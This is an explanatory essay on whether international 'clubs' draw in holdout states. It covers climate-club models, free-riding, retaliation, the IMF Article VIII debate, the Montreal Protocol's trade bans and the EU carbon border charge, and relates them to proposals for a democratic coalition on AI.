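# Club-based governance and whether coalitions of the willing draw in holdouts

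## What a club is and why states stay out of one

In club-based governance, the states or companies that are ready to accept an international rule begin without the others. Members accept common rules and in return receive benefits that outsiders do not get, or avoid penalties that outsiders face. Governments have built clubs around trade, nuclear technology, bank supervision and the ozone layer, and several proposals for governing artificial intelligence now take the same approach. In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that democracies form a coalition on AI and draw in the rest of the world by making membership "more and more attractive" and staying out less so. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

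Holdouts are states or firms that stay outside a club even though their participation matters to its purpose. The proposal depends on the prediction that what the club does will change their minds. This has happened in some past cases, the opposite has happened in others, and in a good many a state joined for reasons that had little to do with the club.

### What makes a club work

The economist James Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, illustrated the idea with a swimming pool. A pool costs more than it is worth to one household, so nobody builds one alone, but several households can split the bill. Each additional household lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded. The club is at its best size when the crowding from one more member would offset the saving. Buchanan classified goods by this best size, which ranges from one person for a pair of shoes to no limit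 for a purely public good, which everybody can use without leaving less for others. Club goods lie in between. Their owners can also exclude people who have not paid, a property that Marciano (2021) treats as central in *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea.

Clubs of states use exclusion to encourage outsiders to join, whereas Buchanan asked when a club should stop admitting people. The founders of a climate club want every state to join, because its main product is a public good that outsiders enjoy anyway. They therefore add something they can restrict to members, such as low tariffs or access to a technology. This is the club benefit, and much of the debate over whether clubs grow is about whether it is valuable enough to make states join.

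Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, listed four conditions for a successful club. There must be a good that members can share. Each member must come out ahead after paying its dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. And the membership must be stable, meaning that no member wants to leave. In Nordhaus's account of the trading system, the good is access to other countries' markets and the dues are a country's own low trade barriers. The third condition is often the hardest to meet. A tariff on an outsider's steel also raises costs for members' carmakers, and a ban on chip exports reduces sales for members' chip firms.

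A club can meet all four of Nordhaus's conditions and never grow, because they concern only whether members want to leave. A coalition is fully stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, so a small coalition that is fully stable stays small. Buchanan noted in a footnote that his theory covers people who join for the costs and benefits, not those who join for the company. A coalition of like-minded democracies involves both motives, so how easily its founders sign up is weak evidence of whether other states would join.

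### Free-riding and the consent rule

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising the same restraint. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman (2011) uses fishing on the high seas as an example in *The Consent Problem in International Law*. The fishing states would do better together if they all cut their catch and the stock recovered. But each state does best if it keeps fishing freely while the others cut, and if enough states reason this way, the agreement never forms. Handing the quotas to an international organisation does not solve the problem, because a state can decline to join the organisation for the same reason it would decline the quota.

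Nordhaus estimates how large the problem is for climate, under the simplifying assumption that countries differ only in size. A country acting alone counts only the damage its emissions do at home. In a world of ten equal countries, each would suffer a tenth of the damage from its own emissions, so each would set its carbon price at a tenth of the level that would be best for all ten together. With the real sizes of national economies, the figure is about 12 percent.

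Small groups cooperate better than large ones. According to Marciano, Buchanan thought that people in a small group adjust to one another because each can see their own conduct changing what the others do. In a large group, he thought, each person treats the rest as part of the environment and contributes nothing. This is a problem for a coalition that starts small and plans to grow, since its founders may cooperate well partly because they are few.

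A government can stop free-riding within its own country with taxes and fines, but the law of treaties makes this difficult between states. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, which Article 35 requires it to give expressly and in writing. Article 52 makes a treaty void if one side procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The article names only force, so clubs use tariffs, export bans and payments instead.

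Guzman objects that the consent rule favours the status quo. A reform that would help most states a great deal and hurt one a little still needs that state's consent. The European Union is the conspicuous exception. Its members gave common institutions the power to make some decisions over a single government's objection, and no AI coalition has a similar arrangement.

### Four kinds of holdout

Only some holdouts are free-riding. States stay out of a club for at least four reasons, and pressure that works on one kind of holdout can fail on another or make matters worse.

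A free-rider supports the club's goal but would rather not pay for it. Because it doesn't object to the rules, the club only has to make staying out cost more than joining. Nordhaus designed the climate club for this kind of holdout, with members charging a uniform tariff on imports from every country outside the club.

Another kind of state wants what the club forbids: a nuclear weapon, mines along a border, an AI system for its armed forces. A penalty then has to outweigh the value the government places on its security, and a modest tariff is unlikely to. Denying the state the technology may slow it down without changing its mind. Protection by an ally might persuade it, because that removes a reason for wanting the weapon. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) says of frontier AI that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual limits on military capabilities, and that governments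 pursuing growth do not want the friction of regulation. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft of a strict treaty, also acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies and armies, will join only if membership fits their security and economic interests. Guzman allows that sometimes no bargain is possible, because the least that one side demands is more than the other can give.

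Some states agree with the goal but lack the money, the trained inspectors or the substitute for the banned technology that they would need to comply. A penalty makes such a state poorer and even less able to comply. It needs funds, equipment or time instead. Guzman gives roughly this explanation for why some states stayed out of the 1997 treaty against landmines, which had 156 parties when Guzman wrote. In Guzman's view, the others were not offered enough to join. That explanation fits a poor country better than a government convinced that mines protect its border.

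The rival that rejects the club's leadership may object less to the content of the rules than to who wrote them and to the junior place it would occupy as a latecomer. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new China-backed body, contrasts two ways of founding an AI institution. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, defines itself by human rights and its members' shared democratic values. China's proposals refer to openness, equality, respect for sovereignty and development. A non-democratic government can comply with a testing standard but not with a requirement to share democratic values, so a club defined by those values gives this holdout no obvious way to join. A large enough rival can also found its own club, which a poor state or a small free-rider cannot do.

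Governments mix these motives and seldom state them candidly, so their responses to offers are better evidence of why they stay out than their speeches. For example, a state that turns down generous funding for compliance was probably not staying out for lack of money.

### Levers and outcomes

Clubs can influence outsiders in four ways: closing markets, denying technology, sharing benefits and affecting reputations. Closing markets, by taxing or refusing an outsider's goods, is the most familiar non-member penalty, meaning a harm that members impose on outsiders for being outside. It makes the outsider's trade with members depend on whether it cooperates. Nordhaus gives the example of a treaty to preserve whales, whose members put a duty on related imports from a country that will not cooperate. Trade is tempting to link to because, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) observe in *Coercive Trade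 Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cooperation on trade suffers less from free-riding than cooperation on a global public good does.

Denying technology to outsiders depends on the members making something that others cannot easily copy. A supplier group is a set of states that make a sensitive technology and agree on who may buy it. Their refusal to sell may lead an outsider to negotiate for access. It may also just keep the outsider weak, which can be useful but does not bring it into the club, and it gives the outsider a reason to build its own supply. Amodei's plan relies heavily on denying technology, with chips moving freely inside the coalition and adversaries cut off.

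Shared benefits reward states for joining with money, know-how, or cheaper or earlier access to a product. They best suit states that cannot afford to comply, but they become expensive if free-riders learn to falsely claim that they can't afford it. Reputation works through the standing a government loses with its voters, allies or investors when it stays outside. It requires little from members, but researchers have great trouble measuring it.

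A club grows when its levers work. Each accession, meaning a state's entry into a treaty that others have already negotiated, leaves the remaining outsiders a little more isolated, until the club reaches critical mass, the membership beyond which the next state is better off joining than staying out. If the levers are too weak, the club stops growing while important holdouts are still outside. A club can also split the field into rival blocs, meaning two or more clubs with competing rules for the same activity. Strong pressure can lead to a split as well as to growth, since an export ban that makes membership more valuable also makes an alternative supplier more valuable.

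How much a stall in membership matters depends on the problem the club addresses. A trade club that lacks a few countries still gives its members cheaper goods. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei, argues that missing members matter more for AI, because a biological weapon designed with a frontier model threatens people whatever side their government is on. One capable holdout may therefore be enough to defeat the club's purpose.

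### Drawn in, or joining anyway

A long list of members does not show that a club drew anybody in, because those states might have followed the rules anyway. Political scientists debated this problem in 2005 using the example of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Countries that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict current international payments, such as a resident's purchase of foreign currency to pay for imports.

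*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Jana von Stein, 2005) uses yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The treaty appears very effective in the raw data, where signatories restricted payments in about 26 percent of yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 percent. An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the two groups and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

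The problem is that many countries removed their restrictions before they signed. Among eventual signatories, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent roughly four years before signature, and once von Stein controlled for other factors, their behaviour in those years was indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. The IMF encouraged members to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein likens the raw comparison to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. After correcting statistically for factors that can't be measured directly, such as a government's real commitment to liberal economic policy, von Stein concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

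In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Governments that intend to comply are the ones that sign, and once they have signed, backing out has worse consequences for them. They also disputed the statistics. When they matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they got an effect close to the original estimate, and in one matched sample the fall in restrictions before signing almost disappeared, with their frequency going only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent of the time. They are right that early compliance does not rule out a treaty effect, because a government that plans to sign has every reason to reform first. But early compliance does not prove an effect either, because a government that reforms for domestic reasons and signs afterwards would produce the same data.

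Article VIII is also a narrow test of clubs. The IMF neither rewarded countries directly for signing nor punished them for refusing, so reputation was the main lever. When a club does have penalties and rewards, the first question is why the state joined. A club has drawn in a holdout if the state stayed out when it could have joined, one of the levers then changed what it stood to gain or lose, and it went on to accept rules that it would not otherwise have followed.

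Nobody can directly observe whether a club's pressure caused a state to join. A historian can check whether the decision followed the penalty or a change of government at home, and can look at what similar states did without such pressure. Reforms before entry are evidence of the club's influence if members demanded them as a condition of joining. The depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires members to change what they would have done anyway, also matters. A state that joins a shallow agreement gives up very little and may have joined without pressure.

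Two regimes have lasted long enough, and had enough holdouts, to be useful cases for this test. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. In exchange, those members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

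In 1947, 23 countries concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which lowered tariffs among its members and required each to extend its best terms to all the others. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over those rules in 1995 and has since grown to 166 members. Newcomers such as China, which joined in 2001, had to negotiate their terms of entry with existing members.

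## When penalties on outsiders make a club grow

Climate economists have quantified how a penalty on outsiders can make a club grow. Their models compare what a country would pay inside a club with what it would pay outside, then calculate which countries would join. These models mostly describe free-riders. Nordhaus, for example, assumes that every government maximises its country's economic welfare, and leaves out ideology and short-sightedness.

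### Why clubs without penalties stay small

In Nordhaus's model, a country's welfare (W) is its output (Q), minus what it spends on cutting emissions (A), minus the damage it suffers from climate change (D):

W = Q − A − D

Spending on cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so a cut twice as deep costs four times as much. Damage depends on the whole world's emissions, and each country bears a share of it equal to its share of world output. A government acting alone therefore sets its carbon price at that share of the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions. Nordhaus weights each country's price by its size to get the world average, which amounts to summing the squares of the output shares. This gives the figure of 12 percent of the efficient price. An earlier and fuller model with 12 regions gave 11 percent.

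Two countries can improve on this by counting each other's damage as well as their own. But as more countries join, the temptation to leave grows faster than the benefit of staying. The model in *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) can be worked through by hand. Suppose each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country on its own cuts one unit. Each member of a club of three cuts three units, because it counts the benefit to all three, for a total of nine. If one member leaves, it cuts one unit and the other two cut two each, for a total of five. The leaver loses 4 in benefits and saves 4 in costs, so it is indifferent. In a club of four, one departure reduces the total cut from 16 to 10. The leaver loses 6 in benefits and saves 7.5 in costs, so it leaves.

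The number of countries does not affect this calculation. Nordhaus likewise found that without penalties, only coalitions of two or three members are stable. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be double its level without cooperation but only a fifth of the efficient level.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to show that agreements no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. Hagen and Schneider point out that larger coalitions are possible under some other assumptions about costs, but only when there is little to gain from cooperating. Barrett's result has held up well in later theory. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still attributes the small size of agreements to free-riding. *Two Margins of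 Climate Cooperation* (2025) adds that a stable coalition can shrink over time because rising temperatures widen the gap between what members and outsiders emit.

Nordhaus also tested the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for richer countries and had no penalty for staying out. Every simulation that began with its original members ended with no cooperation. The real treaty did lose the United States and gained no new members, although Nordhaus already knew this outcome when he ran the test.

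Payments might make a club grow without penalties. Dutta and Mateen (2025) also get at most three members when countries make no payments to one another. If members can pay individual outsiders, the club grows to half of all countries, and if outsiders can pay too, full membership becomes possible. Nordhaus rules out such payments because they give members something to fight over. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split. Two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but a majority can overturn any new split in the same way.

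### What a tariff changes

Members could punish a departing country by cutting their own emissions less, but they would then suffer the extra warming too. A tariff avoids this problem because it reduces the country's gains from trade instead of adding to warming. A low tariff can even leave the members better off. When a large importer taxes a foreign product, it buys less of it and the seller has to lower the price. Hagen and Schneider explain that the gain from the lower price rises in proportion to the tariff, while the loss from reduced trade rises with the square of the tariff. The importer therefore gains only if the tariff is low, and the world as a whole loses even then.

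Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club that all other high-income countries have joined. Members must set a carbon price of at least $25 a ton. The table gives the effects on the United States in billions of dollars a year, with and without a 4 percent tariff on everything that members import from outsiders.

| US decision | Cost of cuts | Damage avoided | Trade | Total |
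|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, joins | −11.9 | +10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No tariff, stays out | −0.3 | +7.3 | 0 | +7.0 |
| 4% tariff, joins | −11.9 | +10.7 | +36.7 | +35.5 |
| 4% tariff, stays out | −0.3 | +7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining without the tariff, but gain $44.1 billion by joining with it. Of that $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from escaping other countries' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion, about 70 percent, comes from the tariffs the United States would itself charge the remaining outsiders. That part of the incentive shrinks as more countries join and disappears when none are left outside. In a separate calculation with a 2 percent tariff, Nordhaus estimates that the United States would lose $10 billion a year by being the only country outside.

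The full study divides the world into 15 regions and combines four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent, to make 44 versions of the club. For each version, a computer starts with a set of members, picks a group of regions at random and switches them in or out. It keeps the change if every region in the group gains. A club counts as stable only when no group can do better by switching, which is a stricter test than checking whether any single country wants to leave. The search found a stable club in 38 of the 44 versions. In the other six, it cycled among clubs of similar size.

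No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a tariff of about 3 percent was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 percent tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, most regions joined only at the highest tariffs, and some stayed out even at 10 percent.

The strict club fails because a higher carbon price makes joining more expensive but doesn't raise the tariff on outsiders. Raising the price from $25 to $100 a ton increases the required cut in emissions from 18 to 72 percent, which makes the cut sixteen times as expensive. Some regions choose to pay the tariff instead, which leaves fewer members to charge it and weakens the penalty for the other regions. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50.

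Regions with carbon-intensive economies joined least often. Across all versions with a tariff, Canada joined 88 percent of the time and the European Union 83 percent, compared with 63 percent for China, 53 percent for India and 45 percent for South Africa.

### Critical mass and the order of joining

One accession can cause another because each new member adds its own tariff to the penalty on outsiders. In an invented example, five states of equal size would lose 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.4 by joining a club, net of any gains from following its rules. Each member inflicts a loss of 0.3 on every outsider. The first state joins without loss, and the others decide in turn.

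| Members so far | Loss from staying out | Next state's cost of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Joins |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Joins |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Joins |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Stays out |

Four states join. If the third state's cost were 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would stay out, because the two existing members can inflict a loss of only 0.6. The fourth state would join a club of three but not a club of two, so it would stay out too. A slightly higher cost for one state would therefore cut the membership from four to two.

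The critical mass in this second case is three members. The founders could reach it by paying the third state a little over 0.1 to join. The fourth would follow, and the founders could then stop paying, because leaving would cost the third state 0.9 and staying costs it 0.7. Or the fourth state might sign at the start for its own reasons, perhaps because a sympathetic government is in office. The second and third would then join to avoid the penalty. With the same costs, the club ends up with two members or four depending on who joins first.

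The larger club is vulnerable to a joint exit by the third and fourth states. Each stays because the other would penalise it for leaving. If they left together, each would face a penalty of only 0.6 from the two remaining members, which is less than it pays to belong. Nordhaus's test for stability is designed to detect this kind of joint exit.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, modelled a similar cascade using real data on trade and emissions for 18 industries and 19 countries and regions. They first considered governments acting separately and taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, roughly as the EU's carbon border charge does. Even the best-designed taxes of this kind delivered only 3.4 percent of the extra emissions cuts that full cooperation would bring.

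They give three reasons. First, a tax based on a foreign industry's average emissions gives individual firms no reason to become cleaner, though the EU's scheme may partly avoid this by measuring firms' own emissions. Second, industries that trade little relative to their output produce over 80 percent of the emissions from production. Third, when the taxes reduce demand for fuel, its price falls, so countries without a carbon price burn more of it.

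Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that tariffs did far more when countries could escape them by joining a club. In this scenario, a core group founds the club and charges outsiders the tariffs that most benefit its members, and the outsiders retaliate. The researchers then looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

| Founders | Highest carbon price with full membership | Cut in world emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
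|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

Bigger founders can demand more because they control access to more of the world's markets. When the EU and the United States start the club, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Turkey and a group of smaller Eurasian economies join in the first round. Russia and most of Latin America, which now face penalties from the newcomers as well, join next. China joins in the fifth round, and Australia and India join last. Countries that trade heavily with the founders tend to join first, much as in the domino theory of trade agreements.

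These rounds are steps in a calculation and have no dates. For the calculation, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that leaving harms a country more as the club grows, partly by damaging its reputation. Otherwise, a larger club might make fossil fuel so cheap that some countries would prefer to be outside. They checked that the final club, with every country in it, is stable even without this assumption.

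The predicted order of joining also depends on the model. Bourany (2025) repeated the exercise in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* and found that the EU joined first, China in the second round and the United States only in the third. The two exercises differ in their starting members as well as their economics, but a coalition would be unwise to rely on either sequence.

### A broad club or a strict one

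Founders who want strict rules face a difficult choice, because other countries often want weaker ones. Nordhaus assumed that a ton of emissions does $25 of damage and calculated which carbon price each region would choose for the whole club. The EU preferred $38 and the United States $28, but China preferred $14 and South Africa $9.

Bourany looked for the combination of carbon price, tariff and membership that would maximize world welfare, given that countries can leave. The best club charges $114 a ton, compared with the $131 that would be best if no country could leave. The lower price keeps several countries in South Asia and South America in the club. The club puts a 48 percent tariff on outsiders, does not include Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran or Nigeria, and cuts world emissions by 38 percent. Bringing Russia in would mean lowering the price to around $50, and the weaker emissions cuts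 everywhere else would outweigh the gain.

Higher tariffs do not solve this problem, because they can at most cut a country off from its export markets. Bourany estimated that even under a 500 percent tariff, Russia and the Middle East would lose less than Europe or East Asia, where the loss would be more than 5 percent of consumption. Yet Russia and the Middle East gain the most from ignoring the club's rules, close to 4 percent of consumption compared with 1.5 percent for Europe. Oil exporters have more reason to stay out than ordinary free-riders, because much of their income comes from the oil use that the club wants to reduce.

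In Bourany's model, a smaller club with a carbon price of $155 cuts emissions by almost as much as the broader club does. But its members pay much more for those cuts, and the gain in world welfare falls from 6 percent to 4.8 percent.

The form of the penalty also makes a large difference. If Bourany's club replaced the general tariff with a charge on the carbon in imports, it would have to charge outsiders $1,250 a ton, about eleven times what members pay. If trade rules required the two prices to be equal, the club's best option would be $45 a ton, and many more countries would stay outside. A charge that treats foreign and domestic producers alike is easier to defend as fair, but it gives countries little reason to join.

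Estimates of how high the tariff has to be vary widely. Nordhaus's model requires a 5 percent tariff to support a $50 carbon price. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's penalties come to about 17 percent for a typical product, and Bourany's tariff is 48 percent for a carbon price of $114. The different carbon prices explain part of the gap, but Nordhaus's low figures are still a poor basis for expecting a mild penalty to be enough.

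### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus's low tariffs also depend on outsiders not retaliating. His proposal would change international trade law to permit the club's tariff and forbid any response. But outsiders would have to accept those changes, which brings back the problem of consent that the tariff was supposed to solve. Retaliation is a real possibility. Hagen and Schneider note that China had already threatened a trade war if other countries imposed carbon charges at their borders.

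Their own model lets outsiders respond with the same tariff. Each pair of countries on opposite sides is then in a small trade war that leaves both worse off, so a country wants to be on the side with fewer opponents. If there are 15 equal countries, a member of a club of five is in a trade war with ten outsiders but would face only the four remaining members if it left, so the tariffs give it a reason to leave. They give a member of a club of twelve a reason to stay, because it faces three outsiders now and would face eleven members if it left. Below eight members, just over half of the countries, tariffs make the club less stable than it would be without them.

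Hagen and Schneider then simulated 15 unequal regions using 2011 data. Having no club was always stable, because no country gained by starting one alone. Nordhaus had estimated that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the sole member of a club with a 2 percent tariff. Hagen and Schneider found that if outsiders retaliated, it would lose about $10 billion, and China in the same position would lose about $30 billion. In most of their scenarios, a coalition that was stable without tariffs collapsed when it introduced them. Full membership remained possible if tariffs were high enough and the club was already large, with the turning point at well over half of the world's economy.

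Hagen and Schneider later concluded, in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, that using sanctions to make a club grow cannot succeed unless both Europe and the United States are members. They cite a 2017 study by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford, which found that even a trade war might not bring the United States in because its market power is so large. Hagen and Schneider's advice to founders is the title of their 2022 article, *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*.

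Farrokhi and Lashkaripour are more optimistic, even though outsiders retaliate in their model too. One likely reason is that their founders stay in the club as long as it leaves them better off than before it existed, whereas any member of Hagen and Schneider's club leaves as soon as it would gain by doing so. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also set the carbon price low enough to bring every country in. That price is $36 when the EU starts alone, although they put the damage from a ton of emissions at $156. Countries also trade very unequally, so Turkey may lose more from European tariffs if it stays out than from the retaliation of all outsiders if it joins, which cannot happen in a model with equal countries. Together, the two studies suggest that a small group of founders has a chance if it is firmly committed, asks for little at first and buys a large share of its neighbours' exports.

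Bourany found that mild retaliation can harm a club more than full retaliation. When outsiders retaliated with a tenth of the club's tariff, the club could only sustain a carbon price below $100. When they matched the tariff in full, a large club could escalate to tariffs of 100 percent and bring in every country at a carbon price of $131, because a trade war would hurt the outsiders more. Nobody pays those tariffs once every country has joined. But outsiders must believe that the club would carry out the threat, and doing so would hurt members too.

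All these models also allow only one club. Nordhaus chose this partly for practical reasons. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 different single clubs, which a computer can search, but allowing several clubs at once raises the number of possible arrangements to around a trillion. The simplification is reasonable for climate, where one worldwide treaty is the natural aim, but it means the models cannot show when a penalty would lead to rival blocs.

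A rival could stop a club from growing without imposing any penalties of its own. Suppose, in the five-state example, that a large outsider buys enough of the goods that members are taxing to reduce the loss each member inflicts from 0.3 to 0.15. The second state would then lose 0.15 by staying out and 0.2 by joining, so the club would never have more than one member. A country with a very large market is best placed to do this, and is also the kind of founder a club most needs. When China joined the EU and the United States in founding Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club, the carbon price that every country would accept rose from $53 to $89.

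## Closing markets to outsiders in ozone, carbon and finance

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the closest real-world match for the clubs in these models. It restricted trade with outsiders, and its membership grew from a minority of the world's states to all of them. The European Union's carbon border charge and the public lists of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also make it more expensive for outsiders to reach rich markets. Both have changed laws abroad, but it is less clear that they have changed much else.

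### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and they do the same damage whichever country releases them. Countries outside the treaty could therefore benefit from members' cuts without making their own, and could also attract the CFC factories that members were closing.

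The original terms were modest. Members had to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and freeze both for halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply. Members later agreed to phase out CFCs almost entirely, by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the restrictions first covered ozone-depleting chemicals and were then supposed to extend to goods that depended on them.

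| Trade with outsiders | What members did |
|---|---|
| Imports of the main CFCs and halons | Ban from January 1990 |
| Exports of the main CFCs and halons | Ban from January 1993 |
| Imports of goods containing them, such as refrigerators | List in force from May 1992, with a ban due within a year |
| Imports of goods made with them, such as electronics | Members considered a ban and dropped it in 1993 |

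The treaty also gave exporters a reason to urge their customers to join. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to outsiders. A state could avoid the bans without joining if it submitted data showing that it followed the limits and the members agreed that it did. According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about how much the trade measures were meant to increase membership and how much to stop production from moving abroad.

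Only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The treaty had 163 members by September 1997, and membership became universal in 2009.

### Whether the threat brought them in

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were the main incentive to join and that members never had to impose them, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would benefit members by stopping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. A general tariff to enforce a climate treaty has no such benefit, and Barrett doubts that it would work as well.

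The amended treaty text in UNEP's *Article 4* required every member to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting on 1 January 1990, when few developing countries had joined. "Never" is therefore too strong, but Barrett's point does fit the best-documented case, South Korea.

South Korea joined the treaty in 1992, although it could probably have become self-sufficient in ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the OECD study. Its domestic production rose from 36 percent of consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990. Early estimates of the cost of switching to substitutes were also far higher than the aid on offer. But the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets, and South Korea had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989.

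A year later, members gave up on banning goods made with CFCs. Their technical experts had found that CFCs used to clean electronics left no detectable trace, and that testing other goods would cost far more than it was worth. South Korea had joined at least partly to avoid a penalty that turned out to be unworkable. A threat can evidently succeed before anyone has checked whether it is practical, though a government with good engineers might recognize an impractical threat next time and refuse to join.

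The same penalty had much less effect on India and China. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before members met in London in 1990, even though the treaty already contained the trade restrictions and the ten-year delay. India and China, with nearly 40 percent of the world's people, said they would join only if they received enough money. Much of their future demand for CFCs would come from households in their own countries buying refrigerators, so they were probably less worried than South Korea about losing export markets.

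Members responded by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. By July 2007, Barrett reports, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion. Membership rose quickly once the fund existed.

The OECD study concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the fund and the trade restrictions, but it suggests a sequence. The fund brought in India and China, which gave the treaty critical mass. The market outside the treaty was then so small that joining made sense for almost every other country. This resembles the cascade in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, except that members had to pay for one of the most important steps.

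### Cheap substitutes and helpful companies

The treaty may also have grown because replacing CFCs turned out to be much easier than expected. Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and American consumers saved an estimated $165 million a year on aerosols with cheaper propellants, although American industries had argued that there were no affordable alternatives. If compliance costs little or saves money, a small penalty is enough to make a state join, and some states may need none.

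But the substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* finds that the treaty's restrictions on CFCs led to a substantial increase in research on alternatives. Early members therefore made joining cheaper for later ones, an effect that the climate models in the previous section leave out. This effect would matter less where compliance means giving up a capability that has no substitute.

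Support from industry also does not explain why the founders agreed on limits in 1987. The American chemical company DuPont announced in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives to CFCs in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Barrett notes that the firms making CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. But according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, DuPont's representatives told Congress in 1987 that the science was inconclusive and that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis. The company had prepared for regulation without accepting the case for it. DuPont's later enthusiasm can help to explain why countries joined in the 1990s.

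Countries also joined well before all of them changed their behaviour. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons fell by 88 percent in the European Union and 85 percent in Japan, but rose by 15 percent in South Korea, 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India. The last three were allowed the ten-year delay. They had accepted a real obligation to reach the same end point as rich countries, but it did not yet constrain them.

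The treaty became stricter through a series of amendments, and countries had to ratify separately each one that added new chemicals. In 1997, only 116 of the 163 members had ratified the London amendment, and 72 had ratified the Copenhagen one. A country that had not ratified an amendment counted as an outsider for trade in the chemicals it covered. Members could therefore start with terms that many states would accept and enforce each new demand with the same trade penalty, which eased the trade-off between a broad club and a strict one.

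### A carbon charge that other governments can collect

The Montreal Protocol's members gave up on judging imports by how they were made, but the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) does so. It requires importers to declare the emissions released in producing cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen, and to have an independent verifier check the figures. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and those bringing in more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year have owed money since January 2026.

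The charge mirrors the EU's own carbon market, in which companies need an allowance for each ton they emit. Importers buy certificates at the same price, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. If allowances cost €80 a ton and a foreign steelmaker has paid €30 a ton at home, the importer owes €50 a ton once the charge applies in full. If the steelmaker's government raised its own price to €80, the importer would owe nothing. The total cost of the steel would be the same, but the extra €50 would stay in the steelmaker's country.

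This makes a carbon price look free to the exporting country, but only for goods it sells to the EU. An ordinary carbon price also applies to steel the country uses at home or sells elsewhere, where there is no European charge to avoid. The incentive to adopt one should therefore be strongest where a large share of production goes to Europe.

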